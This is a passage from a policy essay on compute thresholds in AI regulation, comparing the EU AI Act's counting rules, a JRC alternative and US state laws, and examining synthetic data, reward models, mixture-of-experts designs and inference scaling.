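The premise that the law counts only training FLOP is nearly true of the three state laws. It is false of the EU, where the Commission can designate Light, and Heavy's provider can contest the presumption. The two providers still start from unequal positions there, because Heavy's has to rebut the presumption while Light's can wait to see whether the Commission designates its model.

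The charge of bias is therefore strongest against the state laws, but only for pairs of models on opposite sides of 10^26 FLOP. If a company trained Heavy's successor with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and a rival built an equally capable model with 5 × 10^25, the state laws would cover the first model and have no way to cover the second.

### Hooker's wider critique

Hooker criticises compute thresholds partly because they favour some kinds of models over others. She concludes more broadly that they are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", even for the large language models they suit best.

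Hooker objects that no legislature has explained its choice of number. A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations would make sense if some danger were known to appear at about that scale, but researchers are poor at predicting which abilities models will gain with more compute. Some harms that do increase with scale, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, already occur in models far below either threshold. The revoked US order's lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, shows how a threshold can be set in the wrong place. One protein model, xTrimoPGLM, soon exceeded it by a factor of six, yet Hooker sees no sign that this model and its near rivals are decidedly riskier than earlier ones.

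Hooker also compares AI with fields where fixed thresholds work. Doctors can use a fixed birth weight to decide which babies need extra care because the distribution of birth weights barely changes from year to year. The relation between compute and performance changes quickly, so a threshold that was sensible when lawmakers chose it may soon be too high or too low. Once a threshold determines which companies have duties, they also have a reason to keep their compute below it. Hooker cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

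Heim and Koessler reply that her essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them. But they also cite her when they concede that compute is a crude proxy. The two sides agree more on the facts than their conclusions suggest, and they disagree mainly about how far a law can reasonably rely on such a proxy.

### Technological neutrality

In EU lawmaking, the principle that rules should not favour one technology over another is called technological neutrality. It is part of the Commission's guidance on good regulation, and the EU has applied it for years in telecommunications and data protection law. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) distinguish three meanings of the term in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE.

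One meaning of neutrality is non-discrimination, which requires the law to treat technologies that do the same job in the same way. A threshold that covers Heavy and misses Light fails this test. Another is durability, which requires rules that survive technical change, because legislators can't rewrite a statute every six months. The third is that customers, not the state, should decide which technology succeeds. A threshold that pushed developers from Heavy's method to Light's would fail this test. A rule can pass one of these tests and fail another, just as a threshold can cause errors without changing what anyone builds.

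A legal definition that relies on a particular technology can lead to unequal treatment of competing services, as happened in EU telephone law. In 2002 the EU defined a communications service as one that mainly conveys signals over a network, which described ordinary telephony well. Later internet calling services such as Skype were held to fall outside the definition because they ran on top of other companies' networks. Traditional operators therefore had duties that their internet rivals did not, often for doing the same job, and the operators complained until the EU removed the distinction in a later code.

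Meyers and colleagues think the AI Act was more neutral at first. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs, whether the developer wrote its logic by hand or trained it on data. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models, including the compute threshold, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Meyers and colleagues regard this as a clear break with neutrality. They expect companies and officials to put some of their effort into establishing whether a model meets the threshold instead of addressing its actual risks. They also warn that a smaller model derived from a large one can inherit its risks and still fall below the threshold.

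But they don't treat neutrality as absolute. They concede that a law may single out a technology if the criterion is a reasonable proxy for risk, and that rules written in general terms can be harder for small firms to apply. The question is then whether compute tracks risk well enough to justify a threshold that isn't neutral. They doubt it will for long, and they expect the threshold to matter less as the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gains experience and can judge models more directly. They write in a personal capacity, but the CERRE members that supported the project included Amazon and Microsoft, which both have an interest in how the EU regulates AI.

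### The first-filter defence

Defenders of the threshold concede most of these errors but argue that critics are judging it by the wrong standard. A regulator can't examine every model, so it needs a simple way to choose which ones to examine. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold for that and little else. They argue that a crude measure should trigger only duties that are fairly light and easy to reverse, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. More burdensome measures, such as restrictions on release, should depend on the test results.

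Other regulators also use thresholds to decide what to examine further. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The agency carries out the full study only if it does, and doesn't treat the concentration alone as proof of harm.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, defends thresholds from the point of view of small companies. If regulators dropped the threshold and judged every model by its dangerous abilities, every developer would have to pay for slow and expensive tests, which the largest companies could afford but many start-ups could not. Testing every model might catch a few dangerous ones that a threshold would miss, but it would require thousands of tests on models that were never likely to be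 dangerous.

The article also explains why the largest training runs deserve attention first. It focuses on abilities that no model yet has, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. If these abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute, testing those models will give an early warning. If the tests find nothing, the regulator can raise the threshold and wait for the next generation.

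This is a good answer to the complaint about over-inclusion. If Heavy is wrongly covered, its developer has to go through a round of tests but can then show that the model is harmless. The answer is much weaker for under-inclusion, because a two-stage filter corrects only the errors that reach the second stage. If the first stage misses Light, nobody tests it or discovers the mistake.

Transformer's early-warning argument only partly closes that gap. If somebody has already built and tested Heavy, the regulator will know by the time Light appears that models this capable are dangerous, but it may still have no power over Light. The article explicitly sets aside the long-term problem of dangerous abilities spreading to smaller models. For models whose ability depends less on training compute, it suggests counting other kinds of computation, or adding a clause for models with similar capabilities,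 which it calls "a bit of a fudge".

Existing laws also follow the filter principle only in part. Under the AI Act, crossing the compute threshold is enough to trigger duties to reduce risks and secure the model, as well as to report and test. Heim and Koessler hope that the codes of practice, which explain how to comply, will make those duties depend on evaluation results. The American state laws impose light duties, but a developer can't avoid them by showing that its model is harmless. A crude threshold matters less when a law has a better second stage for assessing the models that cross it.

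### Algorithmic progress erodes the number for every paradigm

Better training methods and bias towards one way of building AI are different problems for a compute threshold and have different remedies, but critics often present better methods as further proof of bias. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses inference scaling and distillation under the heading of algorithmic efficiency, and Hooker moves freely between the two problems.

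Mertens and colleagues estimated that shared progress reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.5. If the same reduction applied to the two imaginary models, a developer could match Heavy with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, using the same basic method of one large pre-training run. A developer using Light's method would need about 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Both would then fall below the EU threshold, although neither paradigm would have become more efficient relative to the other.

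The EU could respond by dividing its threshold by 7.5 as well, to about 1.3 × 10^24. That would restore the original position, with the new Heavy above the threshold and the new Light below it. The update would offset the progress but leave the bias unchanged, because one paradigm would still need six times as much compute as the other. Progress would change the bias only if it were uneven across paradigms. For example, if distillation improved faster than pre-training, the gap between them would widen.

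*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advises policymakers to make it possible to change the thresholds' values and, if necessary, their metrics. Changing the value accounts for progress that all developers share, but correcting a bias between paradigms requires a different or additional metric.

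As methods improve, regulators have to lower the threshold to keep covering models of the same ability, but this also brings in more developers, including smaller ones. Heim and Koessler treat the pace of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a regulator might need to lower the threshold. If society gets better at defending itself against cyberattacks, for instance, a given ability becomes less dangerous and the threshold can stay where it is or rise.

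A fixed threshold doesn't keep the regulatory workload constant, because developers are training with more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the number growing faster each year. A fixed threshold can therefore become both more over-inclusive, because it covers more models that are ordinary for their time, and more under-inclusive, because more developers learn to reach a once-alarming level of ability without crossing it.

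### Whether developers respond

Dean Ball argues that developers will take the law into account when they plan their models. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), he contrasts compute thresholds with the Dodd-Frank Act, an American law that regulates banks according to their size. Banks want to grow, so they put up with the stricter rules that come with size. Developers already want to spend less on compute, and a threshold gives them "yet another incentive" to do so. Cohere, which competes with the largest developers, similarly warns in its policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that companies could game the threshold instead of reducing risk.

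The logic is sound, but the size of the effect depends on how much compliance costs compared with training. Ball gives no figure for compliance, and Heim and Koessler estimate the cost of a training run but not of compliance. Suppose compliance costs a hypothetical $2 million per model. That is 29% of the $7 million they give for a run of 10^25 FLOP, 3% of the $70 million for 10^26, and 0.3% of the cost of a run ten times larger again. An expense of that size might well change the plans of a company just above the EU threshold, but it would hardly affect one at the frontier.

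Training with less compute also makes a model less able. At Heim and Koessler's prices, Heavy's developer would save $14 million by stopping at 10^25 FLOP, with or without a law. If it still plans to spend the money, it must think the extra ability is worth more than that. The relationship that Mertens and colleagues found suggests that this cut would lower a score of 50% on their test to about 41%. By the same calculation, a developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could avoid the systemic-risk presumption by giving up less than one percentage point.

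Switching to another paradigm is the response that matters most to the charge of bias, and here Ball's argument partly works against him. At the same prices, training Light costs $3.5 million and training Heavy costs $21 million. A developer who knew how to get equal ability from Light's method would already save $17.5 million by using it, and avoiding $2 million in compliance costs would add only about a ninth to that saving. Most developers will choose the cheaper method when it is available and just as good, with or without the threshold. The threshold is more likely to change their choice when the two methods cost nearly the same, or when compliance brings burdens that are hard to price, such as delay or the risk of a fine.

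If developers were responding to the threshold, the evidence could include bunching, with an unusual number of models just below 10^25 FLOP and a gap just above it. Ball doesn't report this pattern or name a developer that changed a model to stay below a threshold. Meyers and colleagues, like Cohere, describe what companies could or might do. The incentive is plausible, but these arguments don't show that anyone has acted on it.

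Bunching would also be hard to see from outside. Two good estimates of the same model's training compute differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so the public often can't tell a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP from one of 1.2 × 10^25. Providers must notify the Commission only about models that meet the threshold, so notifications wouldn't reveal runs just below it. Even a clear cluster below the threshold might not be caused by the law, since developers also cut compute to save money. The evidence would be stronger if the cluster appeared only after the EU's rules took effect and moved when the Commission changed the threshold. Planning documents showing that a company chose a smaller run or a different method because of the law would be more direct evidence.

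## What the official count includes and leaves out

A developer can stay below a threshold by training its model less or by moving computation into activities that the law doesn't count. Developers now use other models to write training data and grade answers, and they try many designs before settling on one. Two equally capable models can therefore have quite different official totals, depending on which of these activities their developers used.

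In EU law, the count starts from recital 111, a paragraph in the AI Act's preamble that defines cumulative training compute as the computation used in activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (data that a model produces for use in training).

### What providers must count in the EU

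An annex to the European Commission's guidelines explains how to apply the recital. Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and must always count any that contributes directly to updating its parameters. They must also count the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including data they discard. If a model writes 100 sample answers and the provider trains on the best 10, the provider counts the compute for all 100.

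The Commission lets providers leave out evaluations and attacks meant to find the model's weaknesses, since these don't make it more capable. They can also leave out calculations repeated only to save memory, generating synthetic data that anyone can access, and training a teacher model or auxiliary models, which help train another model. For example, a reward model is an auxiliary model that scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

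Exploratory research doesn't count either, because it improves the model only through what people learn from it. This exclusion is hard to avoid, since nobody could say how much of a laboratory's past work to attribute to each new model. But it favours developers that can run many experiments. If a company uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP on test runs and finds a method that cuts its final run from 1.6 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^24, it has used 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP in all. Yet its official total is only 8 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold.

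These rules apply to the threshold of 10^25. For a model that doesn't pose systemic risk, the Commission counts only the compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. A provider checking its model against the lower threshold of 10^23 can therefore ignore some compute that it would have to count toward 10^25.

The list of exclusions may change as technology does. The Commission published the guidelines as a draft in July 2025 and planned to adopt them formally once it had translated them into every EU language, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). In May 2026, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) listed the translations but no revised version.

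### The JRC study's alternative

In their study for the JRC, Erben and colleagues propose a different, "inclusionary-by-default" rule. Computation would count unless it clearly falls outside the definition, because no regulator can predict how developers will train models in a few years. In doubtful cases, the provider would count computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

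They test the rule on AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, its neural network suggested promising options, and a search program explored how the game might continue from them. The search usually found better moves than the network had, so the developers trained the network to predict those moves and repeated the cycle.

The search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training the network on the result took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the parameter updates would miss 99.8% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count the search as well, because the positions it produced suited the network's skill at that point in training and would have been much less useful for training a different network.

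AlphaGo Zero only plays Go, so the EU's rules for general-purpose models wouldn't cover it. But developers train reasoning models in a similar loop, where the model attempts a problem many times and training reinforces the attempts that score well. The JRC proposal and the Commission's general rule would both count the compute used for these attempts. Even a full count understates the effect of this kind of training, because it adds a lot of ability per FLOP.

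Under the proposal, providers also wouldn't have to track techniques in detail if, taken together, they used less than 20% of the training compute, unless the regulator asked. Erben and colleagues chose 20% because it is slightly more than the uncertainty in their estimates. That is a reasonable allowance for measurement error, but it risks exempting techniques that greatly affect what a model can do. Post-training took an estimated 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute, so the exemption could cover much of what made that model good at reasoning.

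They acknowledge that any definition, including theirs, "inadvertently creates incentives for architectures that comply technically" while defeating the purpose of the count. The treatment of synthetic data is one example.

### Synthetic data

The research group Epoch AI discusses these gaps in a 2025 essay written with policy writers at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in how governments regulate its models. One example is phi-4, a small Microsoft model. Generating synthetic data for it with GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, accounted for about 25% of phi-4's pre-training compute budget. Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case.

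Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 2.1 × 10^24 to generate training data. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. If the developer puts the data online for anyone to download, the official total for the same model falls to 8.4 × 10^24 and the presumption of systemic risk no longer applies.

The Commission exempts public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. That is a good reason when the developer collects text from the web without knowing who or what wrote it, but the annex also exempts public data that the developer generated itself. A developer could therefore use the exemption to stay under the threshold by publishing its synthetic data, though this is probably less attractive because competitors could then use the data too.

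Erben and colleagues would instead exclude the compute used to generate data that other developers could reuse to train their models. This would exclude most synthetic text, even if the developer kept it secret, so their proposal counts less of this compute than the Commission's rule does. They admit that it fits poorly with recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

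The narrower rule is easier to apply. A developer that pays to use another company's model over the internet, as OpenAI's customers do with GPT-4o, can't see how many operations each answer takes. The Commission's rule still requires the developer to estimate this number if it keeps the data private. The company that runs the model knows the number but has no obvious reason to disclose it.

Developers also use models to prepare data in ways the annex doesn't mention. Epoch AI gives the example of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which used models to create entire practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Other developers use models to judge the quality of existing text or to add the intermediate steps to a maths problem. The general rule arguably covers this work, because the work makes the trained model more capable, but providers may well differ on how much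 of the compute to count.

### Reward models

Epoch AI also objects that laws ignore the compute used to build reward models, even though the quality of these models' scores determines how much another model can learn from reinforcement learning. A laboratory may have to generate millions of answers to build one. AI systems from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Harmonic reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and OpenAI researchers credited their success partly to reward models. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much compute these models took, so the size of the omission is unclear.

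A case study by Erben and colleagues shows why it is hard to include such models fairly. The Allen Institute for AI used direct preference optimisation to make its model Tülu 405B give more useful answers. Its researchers collected answers to a set of prompts from Tülu and a pool of other models, and had another capable model grade them. They then paired better answers with worse ones and trained Tülu to make the better answers more likely, using an earlier copy of Tülu as a reference.

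Under the JRC proposal, only the final training and the reference copy's calculations count, because other developers could reuse the graded answers. These steps took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, one eighty-thousandth of the 4 × 10^25 used for the original training, so they barely change the compute total. They raised Tülu's average score across a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues call this average gain marginal but warn that such methods can greatly improve particular abilities, including ones that matter for systemic risk.

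Adding the training compute of every model that helped would create a different error. If a small developer paid to have a leading model grade a few thousand answers, it would have to count all of that model's training compute, which would put its own model over the threshold. A fair rule would count only part of that compute, but Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out how much. Even if tests showed exactly how much the grading had improved the new model, nobody could convert that improvement into a share of the grader's training compute.

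The Commission's exclusion of the computation used to train a reward model is therefore defensible. The annex doesn't specifically exempt the computation the reward model uses to score answers, so that probably counts under the general rule. Erben and colleagues would count it if the scores depended on the model being trained. They would also count the computation used to train an auxiliary model if it and the main model learned from each other, as in systems where one model generates images and the other is trained to tell them from real ones.

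### Merged models

Developers can combine the parameters of several trained models into a new one, for example by averaging them. The Commission requires the provider to add up the compute that went into all the parameters it combines. Merging two models separately trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each therefore gives an official total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

The merged model is unlikely to be as capable as one trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP from the start. Erben and colleagues point out that merging models doesn't raise ability in proportion to their combined compute, and they worry that a full count could discourage a promising technique. They would still add up the compute, counting any shared starting model only once. But if the developer kept the two models separate and used a program to send each question to the more suitable one, Erben and colleagues would count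 each model on its own, and neither would reach the threshold.

Erben and colleagues treat a third arrangement more leniently. When a developer uses existing models as the starting parts of one larger model, their rule would count only the part that took the most compute. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP, compared with 10^26 under the Commission's rule. They concede that a developer could exploit their rule by joining a large model to many slightly smaller ones, but they know of no evidence that this is common.

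### Mixture-of-experts models

Because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, its total is much lower than that of a dense model of the same size. Take a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token, trained on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The mixture-of-experts model's training compute is just below the EU threshold. A dense model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on the same text, would take 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds the EU threshold and those in the American state laws. A dense model with only 50 billion parameters would take the same compute as the mixture-of-experts model but have a twentieth as many parameters to store what it learned.

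The count for the mixture-of-experts model is accurate because its training does take fewer operations, but its ability probably doesn't fall by the same proportion. Erben and colleagues describe such designs as reducing computation while maintaining capability, so a threshold will tend to treat them more leniently than equally able dense models. The Commission can partly correct for this because parameter count is one of the criteria it considers when designating models that fall below the threshold.

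### Numerical precision

Computers can store the numbers in a model at higher or lower precision. Training with 16 bits per number is common, and some developers now use 8, which lets a chip perform about twice as many operations per second. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

This rule is fairly neutral because ability depends much more on the number of operations than on their precision. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only slightly better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. Precision mainly affects cost. The earlier example run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP took 26 days at 16 bits. At 8 bits and the same utilisation, it would take about 13 days, so a developer could reach the threshold for roughly half the money.

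More radical designs are harder to classify. BitNet stores each parameter in a single bit and replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that this could reduce the factor of six in the usual formula to as little as 0.16, which would turn a run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP into one of 4.8 × 10^23. But they divide six by the amount of energy saved, and an addition is still an operation even if it uses little energy. Removing every multiplication would cut the total by roughly half, to 9 × 10^24, because the additions would remain.

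If those additions used whole numbers, a provider might argue that they weren't floating-point operations and so didn't count in the EU at all. That argument wouldn't work under the American state laws, which count integer operations too.

### Margins of error

The Commission allows its 30% margin partly because providers may have to estimate training compute before training is complete. Providers can choose their own method but must document their assumptions.

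Erben and colleagues would require two estimates, one from the model's design and one from the hardware, and use their geometric mean (the square root of their product). Suppose the design gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware gives 1.26 × 10^25, a typical gap between the two methods. Their geometric mean, about 1.06 × 10^25, is over the threshold. Under the Commission's rule, a provider that considered the lower estimate accurate to within 30% could report it and stay below the threshold.

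The exclusions also make a total harder to check. Records of chip use cover everything the chips did and don't separate a training run from an abandoned experiment or a safety test. Erben and colleagues therefore advise against excluding particular techniques, since a provider might need to run counted and uncounted work on separate chips to keep accurate records. The Commission's annex excludes several techniques. A cloud company that knows only how many chip-hours a customer used could put an upper limit on the customer's official total but couldn't confirm it.

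### The wording in California

The definition in California's SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention synthetic data or reward models. It also has no list of exclusions like the Commission's.

A developer could argue that generating data is preparation for training and doesn't belong in the total. The revoked US order, from which SB 53 took its threshold, gives that reading some support. Epoch AI interprets the order as counting only pre-training and post-training. California's attorney general could reply that a developer that generates data solely to train a model is using that computation for training. The text of the law doesn't clearly favour either side.

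### One pipeline under two rules

The difference between the Commission's rule and the JRC proposal can decide whether a model is above the EU threshold. A hypothetical developer pre-trains a mixture-of-experts model with 50 billion active parameters on 24 trillion tokens, some of which another model wrote. The developer keeps that synthetic text private. It then uses reinforcement learning, with a reward model it trained separately.

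| Activity | Compute used (FLOP) | Commission's rule | JRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.2 × 10^24 | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic text | 1.8 × 10^24 | Counted | Left out |
| Reinforcement learning, including the model's attempts | 1.2 × 10^24 | Counted | Counted |
| Training the reward model | 6 × 10^23 | Left out | Left out |
| Abandoned experiments | 3 × 10^24 | Left out | Left out |
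| Safety evaluations | 2 × 10^23 | Left out | Left out |
| **Total** | **1.4 × 10^25** | **1.02 × 10^25** | **8.4 × 10^24** |

The model crosses the threshold under the Commission's rule, so the provider must notify the Commission. The model falls 16% short under the JRC proposal. Reinforcement learning makes up only 14% of the JRC total, so the provider could leave it out unless the regulator asked for it. Leaving it out would lower the total to 7.2 × 10^24.

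If the developer had used ten times as much compute at every stage, the totals would be 1.02 × 10^26 and 8.4 × 10^25. SB 53 would then cover the model only if generating synthetic text counts as part of training it.

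## Compute spent when the model answers

None of the official totals includes the computation a model uses to answer its users. The EU counts activities before deployment, and the American state laws count training. This omission mattered little when a chatbot wrote a few hundred tokens per answer. An AI agent working on a hard task can now use tens of millions of tokens, and often does better work as a result.

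Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that compute spent when a model answers could undermine training-compute thresholds in two ways. Someone could give a model trained below the threshold enough inference compute to perform like one trained above it. A developer could also train its next model on the improved answers. Ord made both arguments more starkly in his earlier paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*.

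### Longer reasoning, more attempts and tools

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model write more before it answers. It writes out intermediate steps, checks them and tries another approach if one fails. Writing ten times as much text takes roughly ten times as much compute.

Another way is repeated sampling, where the model attempts the same problem many times and a person or program picks one of the answers. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is:

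1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 5%, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one right answer, and 100 attempts give more than 99%. But the formula applies to a single problem. Using a model's average success rate on a whole test overestimates the gain, as Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. Suppose a model has a 10% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average is 5%, but it will never solve more than half the problems, however many attempts it makes.

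A right answer among a hundred is useful only if there is a way to identify it. A computer can run a program against a set of tests or check a formal proof. Without such a check, a developer might take the most common answer. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes a test of this method on school maths problems. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters made four attempts at each problem, and the majority answer was right 80% of the time. That was within four percentage points of GPT-4o-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, and cost 43% less.

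Agents use inference compute over a series of steps. A surrounding program, often called scaffolding, lets the model run commands, search the web or open files, then feeds the results back so the model can decide what to do next. This can go on for hours. The tools also add abilities, since a search engine can supply facts that the model never learned. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude models much better at programming by connecting them to outside tools and databases. OpenAI's o3 also scored much higher with tools than without them, with the same training compute.

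### Training a model to reason

A model makes much better use of a long answer if its developer has trained it to reason, usually through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This training counts towards the thresholds in both the EU and the American states. Each operation counts the same as one in pre-training, even though it may add far more ability.

The early gains from reasoning models were large. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model for most of 2024, with o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released later that year, run at its highest effort setting (o1-high). Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics test. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. It isn't certain that OpenAI built o1 from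 GPT-4o, though, and part of the gain came from longer answers during the test.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero offers a clearer comparison because the scores come from a single model at different points in its training. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 10% at the start of reinforcement learning to 71% after 8,000 training steps. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

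Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then uses a fifth as much compute on reasoning training. The total is 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites an estimate that reasoning models match non-reasoning models trained with ten times as much compute on certain maths and science tests. By that estimate, this model would perform on those tests like a non-reasoning model trained with nearly 10^26 FLOP, which the EU would presume to pose systemic risk.

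Later training of this kind may add much less. Ord points to Grok 4, for which xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, roughly 10^26 FLOP, yet he sees no significant improvement in performance. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) review earlier work in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*. They report that some studies found shrinking gains as developers added more of this training, and others found that the gains levelled off. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI calls the data thin and thinks the methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

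Nobody therefore has a reliable rate for converting reasoning-training compute into equivalent pre-training compute. The official total is probably most misleading when a developer adds only a modest amount of reasoning training, because that seems to bring the largest gain per FLOP. A developer that uses as much compute for reasoning training as xAI reportedly did will be far over the EU threshold anyway.

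### What more tokens bought in 2026

Some of the best recent evidence comes from the British government's AI Security Institute, which gave AI agents a set of cybersecurity tasks and varied the number of tokens they could use on each. For about 8% of the tasks, the agents succeeded only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. The newest models were still improving with limits above 100 million. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens also improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with limits of up to 5 million tokens.

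A regulator that tests models with a small token limit will therefore underestimate their capabilities. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, urges evaluators to use large limits. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already tells developers to take inference compute into account.

Better models can also make a large token budget unnecessary. In May 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded at nearly all of its longest narrow cyber tasks with only 2.5 million tokens each.

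The gains also slow down. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares spending more tokens on the same agent session with spending them on new sessions and keeping the best result. The best of ten times as many independent attempts has ten-to-one odds of beating the best of the original batch, and each further gain of that size takes ten times as many tokens again. Across four agent systems and four benchmarks, longer sessions at first improved results faster than this but eventually more slowly, and from then on starting a new session was the better use of tokens.

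*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found a firmer limit when agents trained other models to improve them. On a test of school maths, the agent achieved about 90% of its improvement in the first half of its token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder competition maths, scores stopped improving even with extra tokens. The agent kept refining its initial strategy, even when the task needed a different one.

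The benefit of more inference compute also depends on the task. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), agents with larger budgets did better on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but not meaningfully better on a set of exercises in investigating attacks. This pattern comes from only two benchmarks, but if it holds more widely, inference compute helps attackers more than defenders.

Most of these experiments used leading models, which are probably already above the EU threshold. They show that more inference compute improves a strong model, but not that it lets a weaker one catch up. Heim and Koessler's point about improvements available to every developer still applies, since a boost to all models would leave their ranking roughly unchanged.

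### Amplifying a model past the threshold

Ord's earlier paper offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute. Each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. His example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that gets 10,000 times more inference compute, or four orders of magnitude:

24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

The model would perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, or about 6 × 10^26, which Ord rounds up to 10^27. A model trained with a tenth of the EU threshold would then perform like one trained with well over the American thresholds.

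In February 2025, Ord wrote that this could break the whole strategy of using training-compute thresholds. By October he said only that it complicates the strategy. He now stresses that models above the threshold benefit from inference compute too, and that the most capable models will probably still be trained with a lot of compute.

He also concedes that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more inference compute doesn't help. But he expects developers to keep raising it, and he notes that o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. This compares two different models, so it doesn't show that either could make good use of a 10,000-fold increase.

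Ord bases his rule partly on the work of Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*. They studied how far extra inference can replace training, using data from programs that play the board game Hex, write code and solve maths problems. Their estimates depend heavily on the task:

| Kind of task | Reduction in training compute | Increase in compute per answer |
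|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | About 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | About 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check and failures that cost little | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1 million times |

Ord's example assumes that 10,000 times more inference can replace 1,000 times more training. Even in the most favourable row of the table, replacing that much training takes at least 100,000 times more inference. For most language tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson would expect extra inference to bring a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to the level of one trained with about 10^25 before more inference stopped helping.

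The rows differ mainly because of how well answers can be checked. In data from AlphaCode, a DeepMind program that solves coding problems, results kept improving with more attempts when the program could submit every solution. When it could submit only ten, it didn't always choose its best attempts. Its results then levelled off, and extra inference could replace at most about a tenfold increase in training. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model, in which extra compute helps more at inference than in training when a good judge scores the answers and the task is fairly easy. This advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

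Villalobos and Atkinson have low confidence in their estimate for tasks whose answers are easy to check, because it extends a curve to twice the range of their data. In one easier maths test, more attempts eventually stopped helping, even with no limit on their number. They name hacking as a possible example of such a task, which makes sense because an attacker can often see at once whether an attempt has worked. Thresholds may therefore be least reliable for hacking, one of the dangers lawmakers most want to catch. By contrast, an amateur who asks for help with a biological weapon has no easy way to tell which of a hundred answers is right.

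### Ruiloba Portilla's test

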